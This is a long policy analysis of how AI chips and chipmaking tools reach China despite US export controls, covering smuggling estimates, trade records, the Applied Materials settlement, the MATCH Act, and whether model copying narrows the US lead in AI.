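Epoch estimates the number of resold chips by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Both figures come mainly from journalists. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising banned chips and spoke to 25 of them. In August the New York Times found nearly 100 stores and spoke to 11. One dealer described an order of 2,000 chips, while many others had only dozens in stock.

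Epoch's range for 2024 is 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It also estimates that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. In ranges this wide, the geometric midpoint (the square root of the low figure times the high one) is a reasonable central value:

75 dealers × 1,565 chips ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

At the low end of both ranges, dealers would have sold fewer than 8,000 chips that year, and at the high end, 1.8 million. The count therefore depends heavily on a few large dealers. One company, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips during the three-month restriction on the H20 in 2025. The Financial Times put all smuggling in that period at more than $1 billion. Epoch raised its upper limit on sales per dealer for those months to allow for dealers that large.

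For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale count gives a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch then averages the two counts, giving more weight to the diversion count because indictments list specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, which is higher than a simple average of the two medians because both simulations occasionally produce very large totals, and averaging spreads their effect over more of the results. Averaging also narrows the range to between 290,000 and 1.6 million. This narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two counts are largely unrelated. Several of the same deals appear in both counts, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

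Even so, the United States would still lead at any value in this range. The table adds Epoch's estimates to the 1.4 million H100e that China had made or imported legally by the end of 2025, and compares the total with the American 15 million. It leaves out rented chips.

| Smuggled compute | China's total | American multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 H100e | 1.7 million | 9 |
| 660,000 H100e | 2.1 million | 7 |
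| 1.6 million H100e | 3.0 million | 5 |

At the high end, smugglers would have supplied more than half of the compute in China.

### Three estimates that share evidence

CNAS and ChinaTalk have published similar estimates. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk added its own estimate of 312,000 H100e for 2025 to the CNAS figure, for a total of 452,000. The table shows the median estimates in H100e.

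| | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The first two rows differ for 2024 even though they describe the same chips, because ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 as one H100e, while Epoch's conversion accounts for CNAS's assumption that about a third were A100s. For 2025, Epoch's figure is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch assumes that about half of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, each worth more than two H100s.

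The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch's resale count uses CNAS's ranges for the number of dealers and their sales. Epoch and ChinaTalk both drew on the Financial Times report and the Supermicro indictment. That indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. The estimates' agreement mainly shows that analysts with similar evidence and methods reach similar results.

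CNAS made one check of its own, searching three Chinese online marketplaces and finding 132 listings for controlled chips. It inferred a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024 from the stock that some sellers disclosed. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can exaggerate and several may list the same chips.

RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports a much lower estimate from US officials, who believed that about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China and doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000. The Supermicro case makes the 25,000 figure hard to accept for the period through 2025. The $510 million of servers allegedly diverted in a few weeks of 2025 would have contained about 16,000 chips, at the average of about $31,000 per chip in Epoch's data for that case.

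### Trade and procurement records

Customs data offer evidence that doesn't depend on dealers or indictments. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling, since exporters breaking US rules have more reason to hide shipments from Malaysian officials than importers have to hide them from Chinese officials.

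At $31,000 per chip, the gap would represent about 100,000 chips, or between 100,000 and 180,000 H100e depending on how many were Blackwells. The figure would be lower if the Chinese records include the smugglers' markup. A single country would account for a substantial part of Epoch's estimate of 660,000, so the trade data fit that estimate reasonably well. They also make a total near the low end of the range somewhat less likely, since chips also travelled through Singapore, Thailand and other places.

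Trade records can also disagree for ordinary reasons. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, attributes part of a much larger gap between American and Chinese trade figures to under-reported imports. Some of the servers from Malaysia may have contained no restricted chips.

Malaysia's own imports are weaker evidence. It imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The increase raised suspicions that companies were sending chips on to China, but Malaysia was also building many data centres, and import figures don't show how many chips later left the country.

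C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, which sellers had bundled into larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

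These sums are tiny compared with the billions of dollars in the Supermicro case. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the documents, and says its results almost certainly understate the total. Its records are useful mainly as evidence of who buys the chips and which countries they pass through. They also show that restricted chips were still reaching Chinese buyers in early 2026.

Tax records show a larger sale. Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, sold 308 servers with banned Nvidia chips to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. At eight chips per server, that would be about 2,500 chips. The invoices do not show how Sharetronic obtained them.

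### What buyers pay

Smuggled chips cost more than legal ones. Epoch AI estimates that buyers in China may pay 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charges. Journalists have described deals with roughly similar markups. One broker arranged an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip, while Earthmade allegedly paid about $35,000 per chip in the United States. In two other deals, the resale prices were about 1.3 and 2.1 times the original prices.

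The premium suggests that Chinese buyers cannot get enough compute of similar quality legally. If Huawei could supply all the good chips a company wanted, the company would have little reason to pay double for an H100 without a warranty. Even when the controls fail to stop a shipment, they raise the price, and a buyer paying double gets half as many chips for the same money.

The same premium gives smugglers a strong incentive. CNAS estimates that they likely made $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. The premium also has to cover bribes, middlemen and the risk of arrest, so only part of it reflects scarcity.

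Some evidence points the other way. CNAS cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Small Chinese cloud companies may have bought more chips than they could find customers for, even while large developers were short of them. The Sharetronic servers also cost only about $299,000 each, close to the $281,000 that Earthmade allegedly paid. But Sharetronic was selling to its own subsidiary, so the price is a poor guide to the market.

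Most of the price data are from 2024, before BIS restricted the H20. The restriction probably raised the premium by increasing demand for smuggled chips, and Epoch thinks demand fell again when the US government lifted the restriction in July 2025. The premium could also fall because smugglers were bringing in more chips or because Chinese alternatives had improved, so a fall would not by itself show that enforcement was working.

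### Nvidia's denials

Smugglers send servers to China through third countries and intermediary companies. Nvidia long denied that its chips were reaching China illegally, and Tom's Hardware quotes its claim that "there is no evidence of chip diversion". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and cannot fit in a backpack, but Reuters points out that smugglers do not carry servers in backpacks. Critics accuse Nvidia of playing down a well-known risk.

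Nvidia's defenders say the company may have had no verified evidence of diversion and cannot follow every product after a sale. This is plausible for chips that pass through several resellers, but less convincing for Megaspeed, which bought some of its hardware directly from Nvidia. Nvidia had also inspected Megaspeed's sites closely enough to catalogue the chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has publicly asked whether Nvidia knew its client and made a serious effort to prevent leakage.

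The company has since changed its position. After the Earthmade arrest, it called smuggling "a losing proposition — legally, economically and technically" and said its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. It has also set up a committee on export controls and now offers customers software that can show which country a chip is in.

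The technical part of Nvidia's argument has some merit. Nvidia does not service or repair restricted chips in China, and a large data centre needs a lot of engineering support. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well other engineers can repair the hardware. None of the estimates subtracts chips that have failed or sit unused in a warehouse, so less smuggled compute is running than has arrived.

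### After 2025

The estimates from Epoch, CNAS and ChinaTalk all stop at the end of 2025 or earlier. Epoch's median for 2025 is three times its median for 2024, but Epoch does not assume that the growth continued. The H20 restriction had increased demand for smuggled chips in 2025, and prosecutors have since broken up several large operations. Licensed H200 sales could also reduce demand, if the Chinese government lets companies buy the chips. But Taiwan has indicted nine people over smuggled B300s, which are among Nvidia's strongest chips, and the new licence requirement for Southeast Asia came only in November 2026.

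Epoch thinks smugglers moved 480,000 H100e in 2025, about 4% of the roughly 12 million that chip designers sold worldwide. If they moved as much again in 2026, the cumulative total would reach about 1.1 million H100e by the end of the year. If they moved only as much as in 2024, it would be about 820,000. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, smugglers would have to move about 1.2 million H100e in 2026 to keep the same share.

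## How has chipmaking capacity got past the controls, and do the controls speed up its replacement?

Chinese chipmakers have obtained most of their foreign equipment by buying it legally. In 2024 they spent $38 billion with the five leading toolmakers, 66% more than in 2022, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. By comparison, the tools in the largest recent enforcement case were worth about $126 million. Tools are harder to smuggle than chips because they are large and the maker's engineers usually have to install and maintain them.

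The controls have kept EUV machines out of China and probably slowed its growth in 7nm-class chips. But they have also sent Chinese customers to Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and critics argue that this helps China replace foreign technology sooner.

### What the tool controls cover

The five toolmakers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. In 2024, China provided 44% of revenue at Tokyo Electron and 36% at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

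BIS requires a licence to send more than three dozen types of advanced tool to any buyer in China. It also restricts a much wider range of equipment when the buyer is on the Entity List or makes advanced chips.

Many machines in the wider range work for several generations of chip. An etching tool bought for car chips, for example, may also be useful on a 7nm line. An unrestricted Chinese company can buy such a tool without a licence, and American officials may not find out if the company later moves it to another fab.

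### Older lithography machines

In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted ASML's three most advanced DUV scanners, and Chinese orders for two of them fell to zero. Orders for the older NXT:1980i, which the United States restricted only for certain advanced fabs, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The older scanner can also make 7nm-class chips, though less efficiently.

The House Select Committee gives China's share of the lithography machines that ASML sold, by number:

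| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion machines | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry machines | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |

China's share of ASML's revenue was lower because ASML sells its most expensive machines, the EUV scanners, elsewhere.

Lawmakers who want tighter controls argue that Chinese companies buy tools for older fabs and later move them to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Sales figures do not measure how often this happens, because older fabs also have ordinary uses for the NXT:1980i scanner. Even a scanner that stays in an older fab could help if it frees another for advanced chips.

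Some of the purchases were probably stockpiling. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. If chipmakers had bought early to get ahead of new rules, we would expect purchases to surge and then fall. Tighter rules and faster growth in ASML's other markets could also explain part of the fall in China's share.

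### Buyers that are not yet on a list

Restrictions on named companies work only after the government has named the right ones. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of Lam's Chinese revenue from companies already under restrictions fell from 29% to 7%, while the share from all companies under restrictions by February 2025 rose from 39% to 59%. The committee infers that Lam may have replaced restricted customers with others that were taking over the same work. BIS listed several of these other customers only in December 2024.

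The memory maker CXMT is on a US government list, but a sister company in Beijing was not, and all five toolmakers sold to the sister company. The suspended Affiliates Rule would cover a buyer like this only if listed companies owned at least half of it. Chinese companies can also cooperate without owning shares in each other.

The committee did not investigate whether any toolmaker had broken the law, and it accuses none of doing so. It also uses "restricted" broadly, to include companies on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies and those on a Treasury list that limits investment. Neither list by itself requires an export licence.

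### Differences between American, Dutch and Japanese rules

The Netherlands and Japan have their own country-wide controls on advanced tools, but they have not matched all the American restrictions on individual companies. In 2024 the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were under US restrictions at the time. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion, so the two foreign companies made about 84% of these sales. From 2022 to 2024, the American total fell by 56% while the foreign total more than tripled.

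ASML has few competitors in lithography, so its growth there did not come mainly at American companies' expense. Tokyo Electron competes directly with American companies, and each sale it makes to a restricted fab may be one an American rival could not make.

American toolmakers need a licence to service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service it without one, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Machines lose output without maintenance, so servicing preserves some of the capacity China acquired before a ban on new machines took effect.

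Chinese toolmakers also benefit from foreign parts. The House Select Committee recommends controlling the components they need, because a company that cannot make a whole machine may still be able to assemble one from imported subsystems. Optics are particularly hard to replace. Even ASML depends on a single supplier for them, the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, and told investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business if it lost Zeiss for long.

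BIS has also licensed many sales. When it put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it applied a presumption of denial only to tools uniquely required for chips of 10nm or finer. Between then and the end of 2024, two toolmakers submitted 262 applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 149 and denied 27, and the rest were either still pending or returned without a decision. The approved tools were very likely not the most advanced, but SMIC can use general-purpose equipment on several kinds of production line.

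### The Applied Materials settlement

Applied Materials made ion implanters for SMIC. These machines fire charged atoms into a wafer to change how the silicon conducts electricity. Until September 2020, the company shipped the main modules directly to SMIC from Gloucester, Massachusetts.

That spring, Applied Materials had begun planning to move part of the production to South Korea in case the US government restricted some of its customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes how workers in Gloucester partly assembled the modules, then sent them to Korea with the remaining parts. The Korean subsidiary completed and tested the modules, then shipped them to China.

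On 25 September 2020, BIS told the company that it needed a licence to supply SMIC. The next day, a manager wrote that the company had to "go into hyper drive" on Korea. The company applied for licences to ship from Massachusetts, but also continued with the Korean route. BIS says this route needed a licence too, because American goods remain under US export rules wherever they are.

BIS brought 56 charges against Applied Materials. Of these, 54 concerned implanter equipment worth $118 million that reached SMIC between March 2021 and June 2022, and two concerned attempted shipments worth $3.9 million each. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay more than $252 million, the legal maximum and the second-largest penalty in BIS's history, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). It must also carry out two audits. The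 company told Supply Chain Dive that settling was in its and its shareholders' best interest, and that it remained committed to complying with trade rules.

SMIC had bought much more from Applied Materials before the restrictions, paying about $1.4 billion for 180 tools between 2016 and 2020. Many of those tools still work.

### TSMC's dies and the HBM stockpile

China has also obtained finished components that its own factories struggle to make. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend processor and found a die made by TSMC, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and TSMC said it had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020.

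Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of this design and that they had probably gone to Huawei. CSIS, citing government officials, put the number at more than two million. At two dies per Ascend 910C and the same 80% packaging yield as before, two to three million dies would make 800,000 to 1.2 million chips, or about 600,000 to 920,000 H100e. The upper figure is roughly the computing power Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

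China obtained its stockpile of HBM mostly through legal purchases. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were buying extra stock from Samsung in case of new restrictions, and BIS announced a ban on selling HBM to China that December. SemiAnalysis thinks China acquired 13 million foreign stacks, which would supply about 1.3 million 910Cs after packaging losses, so China as a whole would have had enough foreign memory for all the TSMC dies.

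How many years of Chinese production these stockpiles replaced depends on the estimate of Chinese output:

| Stockpile | Chinese output for comparison | Equivalent production time |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies, enough for up to 1.2 million 910Cs | 200,000 Ascends a year (upper limit in a US government estimate for 2025) | 6 years |
| TSMC dies, enough for up to 1.2 million 910Cs | 1.4 million 910Cs a year (the earlier calculation for 20,000 SMIC wafers a month) | 10 months |
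| 13 million HBM stacks | 2 million stacks a year (SemiAnalysis's forecast for CXMT in 2026) | 6.5 years |

The government's figure is much lower than most independent estimates of SMIC's capacity, so six years is probably too high an estimate for the dies. The HBM figure is easier to defend, since Chinese companies were making hardly any HBM when the ban began.

Huawei cannot refill either stockpile easily. The House Select Committee cites an analysis in which foreign components allow Huawei to make 800,000 910Cs in 2025, but memory shortages cut output to around 300,000 in 2026. Judging Chinese manufacturing by Huawei's 2025 output would therefore overestimate what China could make by itself. Another breach of this size could add years of supply even if Chinese factories made no progress.

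### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill introduced in April 2026 that would close several of the gaps in the tool controls. It would ban sales of DUV immersion scanners to all of China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It also names SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the contract chipmaker Hua Hong. Suppliers would need a licence to sell equipment or spare parts to any of these companies' plants or affiliates, or to service their machines, and the government would refuse by default.

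The government would have 150 days to persuade allies to adopt similar rules. Zhang reports that the Senate version allows an extension of up to 90 days. If the talks fail and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to extend US restrictions to foreign companies' tools. ChinaTalk points out that writing the controls into law would also prevent a future president from relaxing them unilaterally.

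The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing in November that his government aimed to stop the bill from passing. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. The House Select Committee quotes former ASML chief executive Peter Wennink as saying that if China were excluded from growth, chipmakers would build the fabs elsewhere and ASML's outlook for 2030 would change little. His comment gives some reason to doubt that ASML would lose the full amount permanently, although the loss could still be painful for a few years.

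The Chinese government also objects and has criticised the plan to add this and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

Congressional leaders have gone ahead with the plan. In early December 2026, the last committee chairman whose approval they needed agreed to include all three measures in the final text of the defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

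The negotiating period could cause more stockpiling. If the president signed the bill at the end of December, allies would have until the end of May 2027 to adopt similar rules, or until late August with the full extension. In the meantime, Chinese fabs could order any scanners and spare parts that Dutch and Japanese rules allowed.

### China's EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which filled almost an entire factory floor. The team included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not made working chips. The government wanted it to make them by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

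Besides producing EUV light, a factory machine must focus it with highly accurate mirrors, align each layer to within a few nanometres, and process wafers day after day with few interruptions. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but chipmakers did not sell chips made with its EUV machines until 2019. China may need less time, because its engineers know that the method works and some of them have worked on ASML's machines.

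China's record with DUV, the previous technology, gives reason for caution. A 2015 Chinese government roadmap set targets of a domestic DUV immersion scanner by 2025 and an EUV machine by 2030. In October 2025 the House Select Committee found that China had not yet produced a commercially viable machine of either kind, although SMIC was reportedly testing an immersion prototype from a company linked to Huawei. In April 2026 Tom's Hardware still had no confirmation that any chipmaker was using Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment's immersion scanner in production.

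The prototype makes it more likely that China will eventually have its own EUV machines, but it adds no chip production today. Regular output of working chips at a useful speed and yield would be much stronger evidence that the lead in lithography is ending.

### Do the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market?

Critics argue that the controls strengthen China's chip industry by removing its best foreign competitors. Buyers who cannot get Nvidia's chips turn to Huawei's, and the revenue pays for better chips, software and factories. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, says US sanctions have given SMIC a captive AI market. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has similarly said that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing chipmaking tools.

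Market shares give the argument some support. The research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed by Global Times. That was 44% fewer than a year earlier and 34% of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips, or 28%. Cambricon, Hygon and the chip companies of Alibaba and Baidu together had another 19%.

The number of chips is again a poor guide to computing power. Nvidia's chips would amount to about 100,000 H100e if they were all H20s and 680,000 if they were all H200s. Huawei's would amount to about 340,000 H100e at Epoch AI's average for 2026. Huawei may therefore have supplied anywhere from half to about three times as much computing power as Nvidia.

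Beijing also caused part of Nvidia's decline. Officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. These measures protect Huawei whether or not the United States allows exports. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 under licence, but Eastland reports that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from weaker chips in China in the three months to October.

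Chinese companies' revenues are also growing quickly. Moore Threads, a Chinese designer of AI chips, had revenue of 1.55 billion yuan (about $230 million) in the third quarter of 2026, almost nineteen times as much as a year earlier. MetaX, another designer, had revenue of 1.5 billion yuan, up 367%. Both are still small, since each earned about a tenth of what Nvidia earned in China over nearly the same period.

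SMIC's results are weaker evidence for the objection. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, with 90.8% coming from Chinese customers. But Global Times reports that co-chief executive Zhao Haijun attributed the better-than-forecast revenue to power-management, specialty memory and controller chips for AI systems. Demand for these chips would probably have grown even if China could buy more from Nvidia, because Nvidia's servers need supporting chips too. CXMT's revenue rose about sevenfold in a year, partly because a shortage had pushed up memory prices.

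### Self-sufficiency was already the policy

China began trying to replace foreign chip technology well before the October 2022 controls. Besides the 2015 roadmap, the government raised $52 billion for its main chip investment fund in 2014 and 2019, and provided an estimated $73 billion in direct funding between 2014 and 2021. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, and at least part of that growth came before the main American controls.

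The controls may still have increased China's effort to replace foreign tools. The fund's most recent round raised at least $48 billion, nearly as much as the first two together. The House Select Committee argues that tighter tool controls would change this effort little, because it is already a top priority and Chinese toolmakers may be unable to use more money. The committee favours tighter controls, but its point about money is plausible when skilled engineers and suitable parts are scarce.

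The Chinese telecommunications analyst Xiang Ligang told Global Times that substitution was unstoppable whether the United States tightened or eased the controls. If he is right, the controls cannot be its main cause. But his statement also serves a political purpose, because it implies that the controls are pointless.

### Limited capacity

A protected market can raise output only if factories can make more chips. SMIC's lines are almost full, and HBM is scarce. Global Times itself lists HBM, advanced packaging and manufacturing capacity among the limits on Chinese production. It also cites a Chinese think tank's estimate that China supplies 6% of the world's AI chips by value but accounts for 20% to 30% of demand. Huawei and its Chinese competitors would therefore have plenty of potential customers even if Nvidia sold much more in China.

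For now, extra demand mostly raises prices and lengthens waiting times. It could have a larger effect later, because higher profits and reliable orders make new fabs easier to finance, but those fabs also need equipment. If China can keep buying foreign tools, restrictions on chips create customers for Chinese fabs while foreign toolmakers help those fabs expand. Effective tool controls would make it harder for the fabs to turn that demand into new capacity, although the controls would also give Chinese toolmakers more reason to develop replacements.

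Although chipmaking capacity is limited, Chinese developers are adapting their software to run on domestic chips. In July 2026 the computer maker Sugon opened a cluster that it says can support more than 100,000 of them. Changing software is expensive, so developers who have already paid to switch from Nvidia may not return even if its chips become available again. This is probably the most lasting benefit of the controls for Chinese chip companies.

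The evidence suggests that the controls have reduced China's chip output so far. They may also increase what China can make in the 2030s, but that is much harder to judge.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Annual figures for Chinese toolmakers' market share would help show whether the controls speed up substitution. If they do, Chinese toolmakers should gain share faster in tools that China cannot import than in similar tools that it can. If Chinese government policy is the main cause, the difference should be small. Chinese companies have so far made most of their gains outside lithography, even though it faces some of the strictest controls. But lithography tools are unusually hard to make, so a fair test would compare tools of about equal difficulty.

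Data on unsold chips would show whether demand or capacity limits production. If Huawei had large stocks of working chips that it could not sell, keeping Nvidia out would help it directly. If it had long waiting lists instead, protection could do little to raise its current output. Zhao expects a severe shortage of chipmaking capacity to last until at least mid-2028, and thinks computing chips may remain scarce after that. Any direct benefit from protection may therefore be hard to see until then.

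The clearest test of whether the controls speed up replacement would be for the US and Chinese governments to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips freely for several years. If orders for Huawei's chips and investment in Chinese fabs then fell, the controls would probably have been an important cause of their growth. The return of the H20 and the H200 licences did not provide this test, because the Chinese government was limiting purchases of foreign chips.

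## Does a lead in chips stay a lead in AI when models and methods can be copied?

A country with far fewer chips may still be able to copy the methods and models that its rival's chips helped produce. In most estimates from 2026, the best downloadable models trailed the best American ones by four to seven months, although the United States had roughly five to eight times as much compute as China. Copying therefore removes much of the lead in what the best models can do, but less of the lead in how widely a country can use them, because every copy of a model needs chips to run.

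### What a rival can copy, and what still takes chips

Methods are the easiest thing to copy. Researchers publish papers and change employers, and a rival that knows something is possible can often work out how to do it. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agentic models that carry out long tasks. At the start of each era, one lab made an advance and pulled ahead, then the others worked out what it had done and caught up. A rival that copies a method avoids the failed experiments behind it, but still has to train and run its own model.

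An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, are published by its developer. Anyone who downloads them gets a finished model and needs chips only to run or adapt it. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), American companies such as Meta pioneered these releases, but Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead them. American developers keep their strongest models closed, so open weights currently give China little of the American advantage.

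In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to answer in the same way. The developer can copy some of the stronger model's skill without seeing the weights, but its own model must already be fairly capable. Anthropic alleges that Chinese laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models on a large scale. It also says the laboratories need a minimum amount of compute to do this well, so tighter chip controls would hinder distillation too. Anthropic gives no figure for how much of Chinese models' performance comes from distillation.

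A thief who steals a closed model's weights gets the whole model without training anything. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single large hard drive. Running a model of that size is much harder than storing it, since just holding one copy in memory would take 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Stolen weights also go out of date as the developer trains better models, and they do not include the data or methods behind them.

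### Falling compute requirements

As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability. More developers can then reach it, but those with the most compute can use the same methods to go further.

Suppose a capability takes 900 units of compute to train, and better methods cut that to a third each year. The leader has 900 units and the rival has 100, and neither buys more chips. The last two columns show how much compute each would have needed in year 0 to get the same results.

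| Year | Compute needed for the capability | What the rival's 100 units are worth | What the leader's 900 units are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 900 |
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 2,700 |
| 2 | 100 | 900 | 8,100 |

The rival reaches the capability after two years, but by then the leader can train something far stronger. The rival stays two years behind:

lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute) = log 9 ÷ log 3 = 2

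If both sides' chips also grew 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold, and the same nine-to-one ratio would amount to a lead of only 13 months, because a given lead in chips represents less time when both sides progress faster.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives evidence that capabilities spread this way. An August 2025 analysis found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Anthropic stresses the leader's advantage, arguing that better methods multiply the value of compute and that developers need compute to discover them. That argument is persuasive for general progress, but it matters less for a task with a fixed standard, such as breaking into a particular network, because a rival's model that can do the task can still do it when the leader has a stronger model.

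### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines many tests into a capabilities index. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only skills used in hacking and cyber defence. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026.

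| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese and American models, overall | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, overall | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, cyber | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

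The first two rows cover different periods and groups of models, so comparing them does not show that China is catching up. The open-model figures could also overstate China's lag, because Anthropic reports that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models closed.

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so its newer figure suggests open models gained ground on cyber tasks. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. Epoch's later estimate, which uses different tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3, does not show that the gap kept narrowing.

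A model that is only months behind can also do much worse on the hardest tasks. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. It scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would get less help from those models.

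The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness. This would make sense if American models usually refuse to write working attacks, because a rival would then have few good answers to copy.

Developers can also tune models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. If that applied fully to Epoch's four-month estimate, the real lag would be nearly eight months. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside companies that may not run them as well as the developer does.

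Even an eight-month lead is shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Minimax and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). At the growth rates in the example above, a ten-to-one ratio would mean a lead of about 14 months. Copied methods, distillation, skilled staff and tuning to tests could all help explain why the lead is shorter, but the available figures don't show how much each contributes.

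### Could the lead grow to 12 to 24 months?

Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories stay close because they get American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres, and American capabilities through distillation. It says the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they closed both routes. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and sells the models they allegedly copy, so it would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends.

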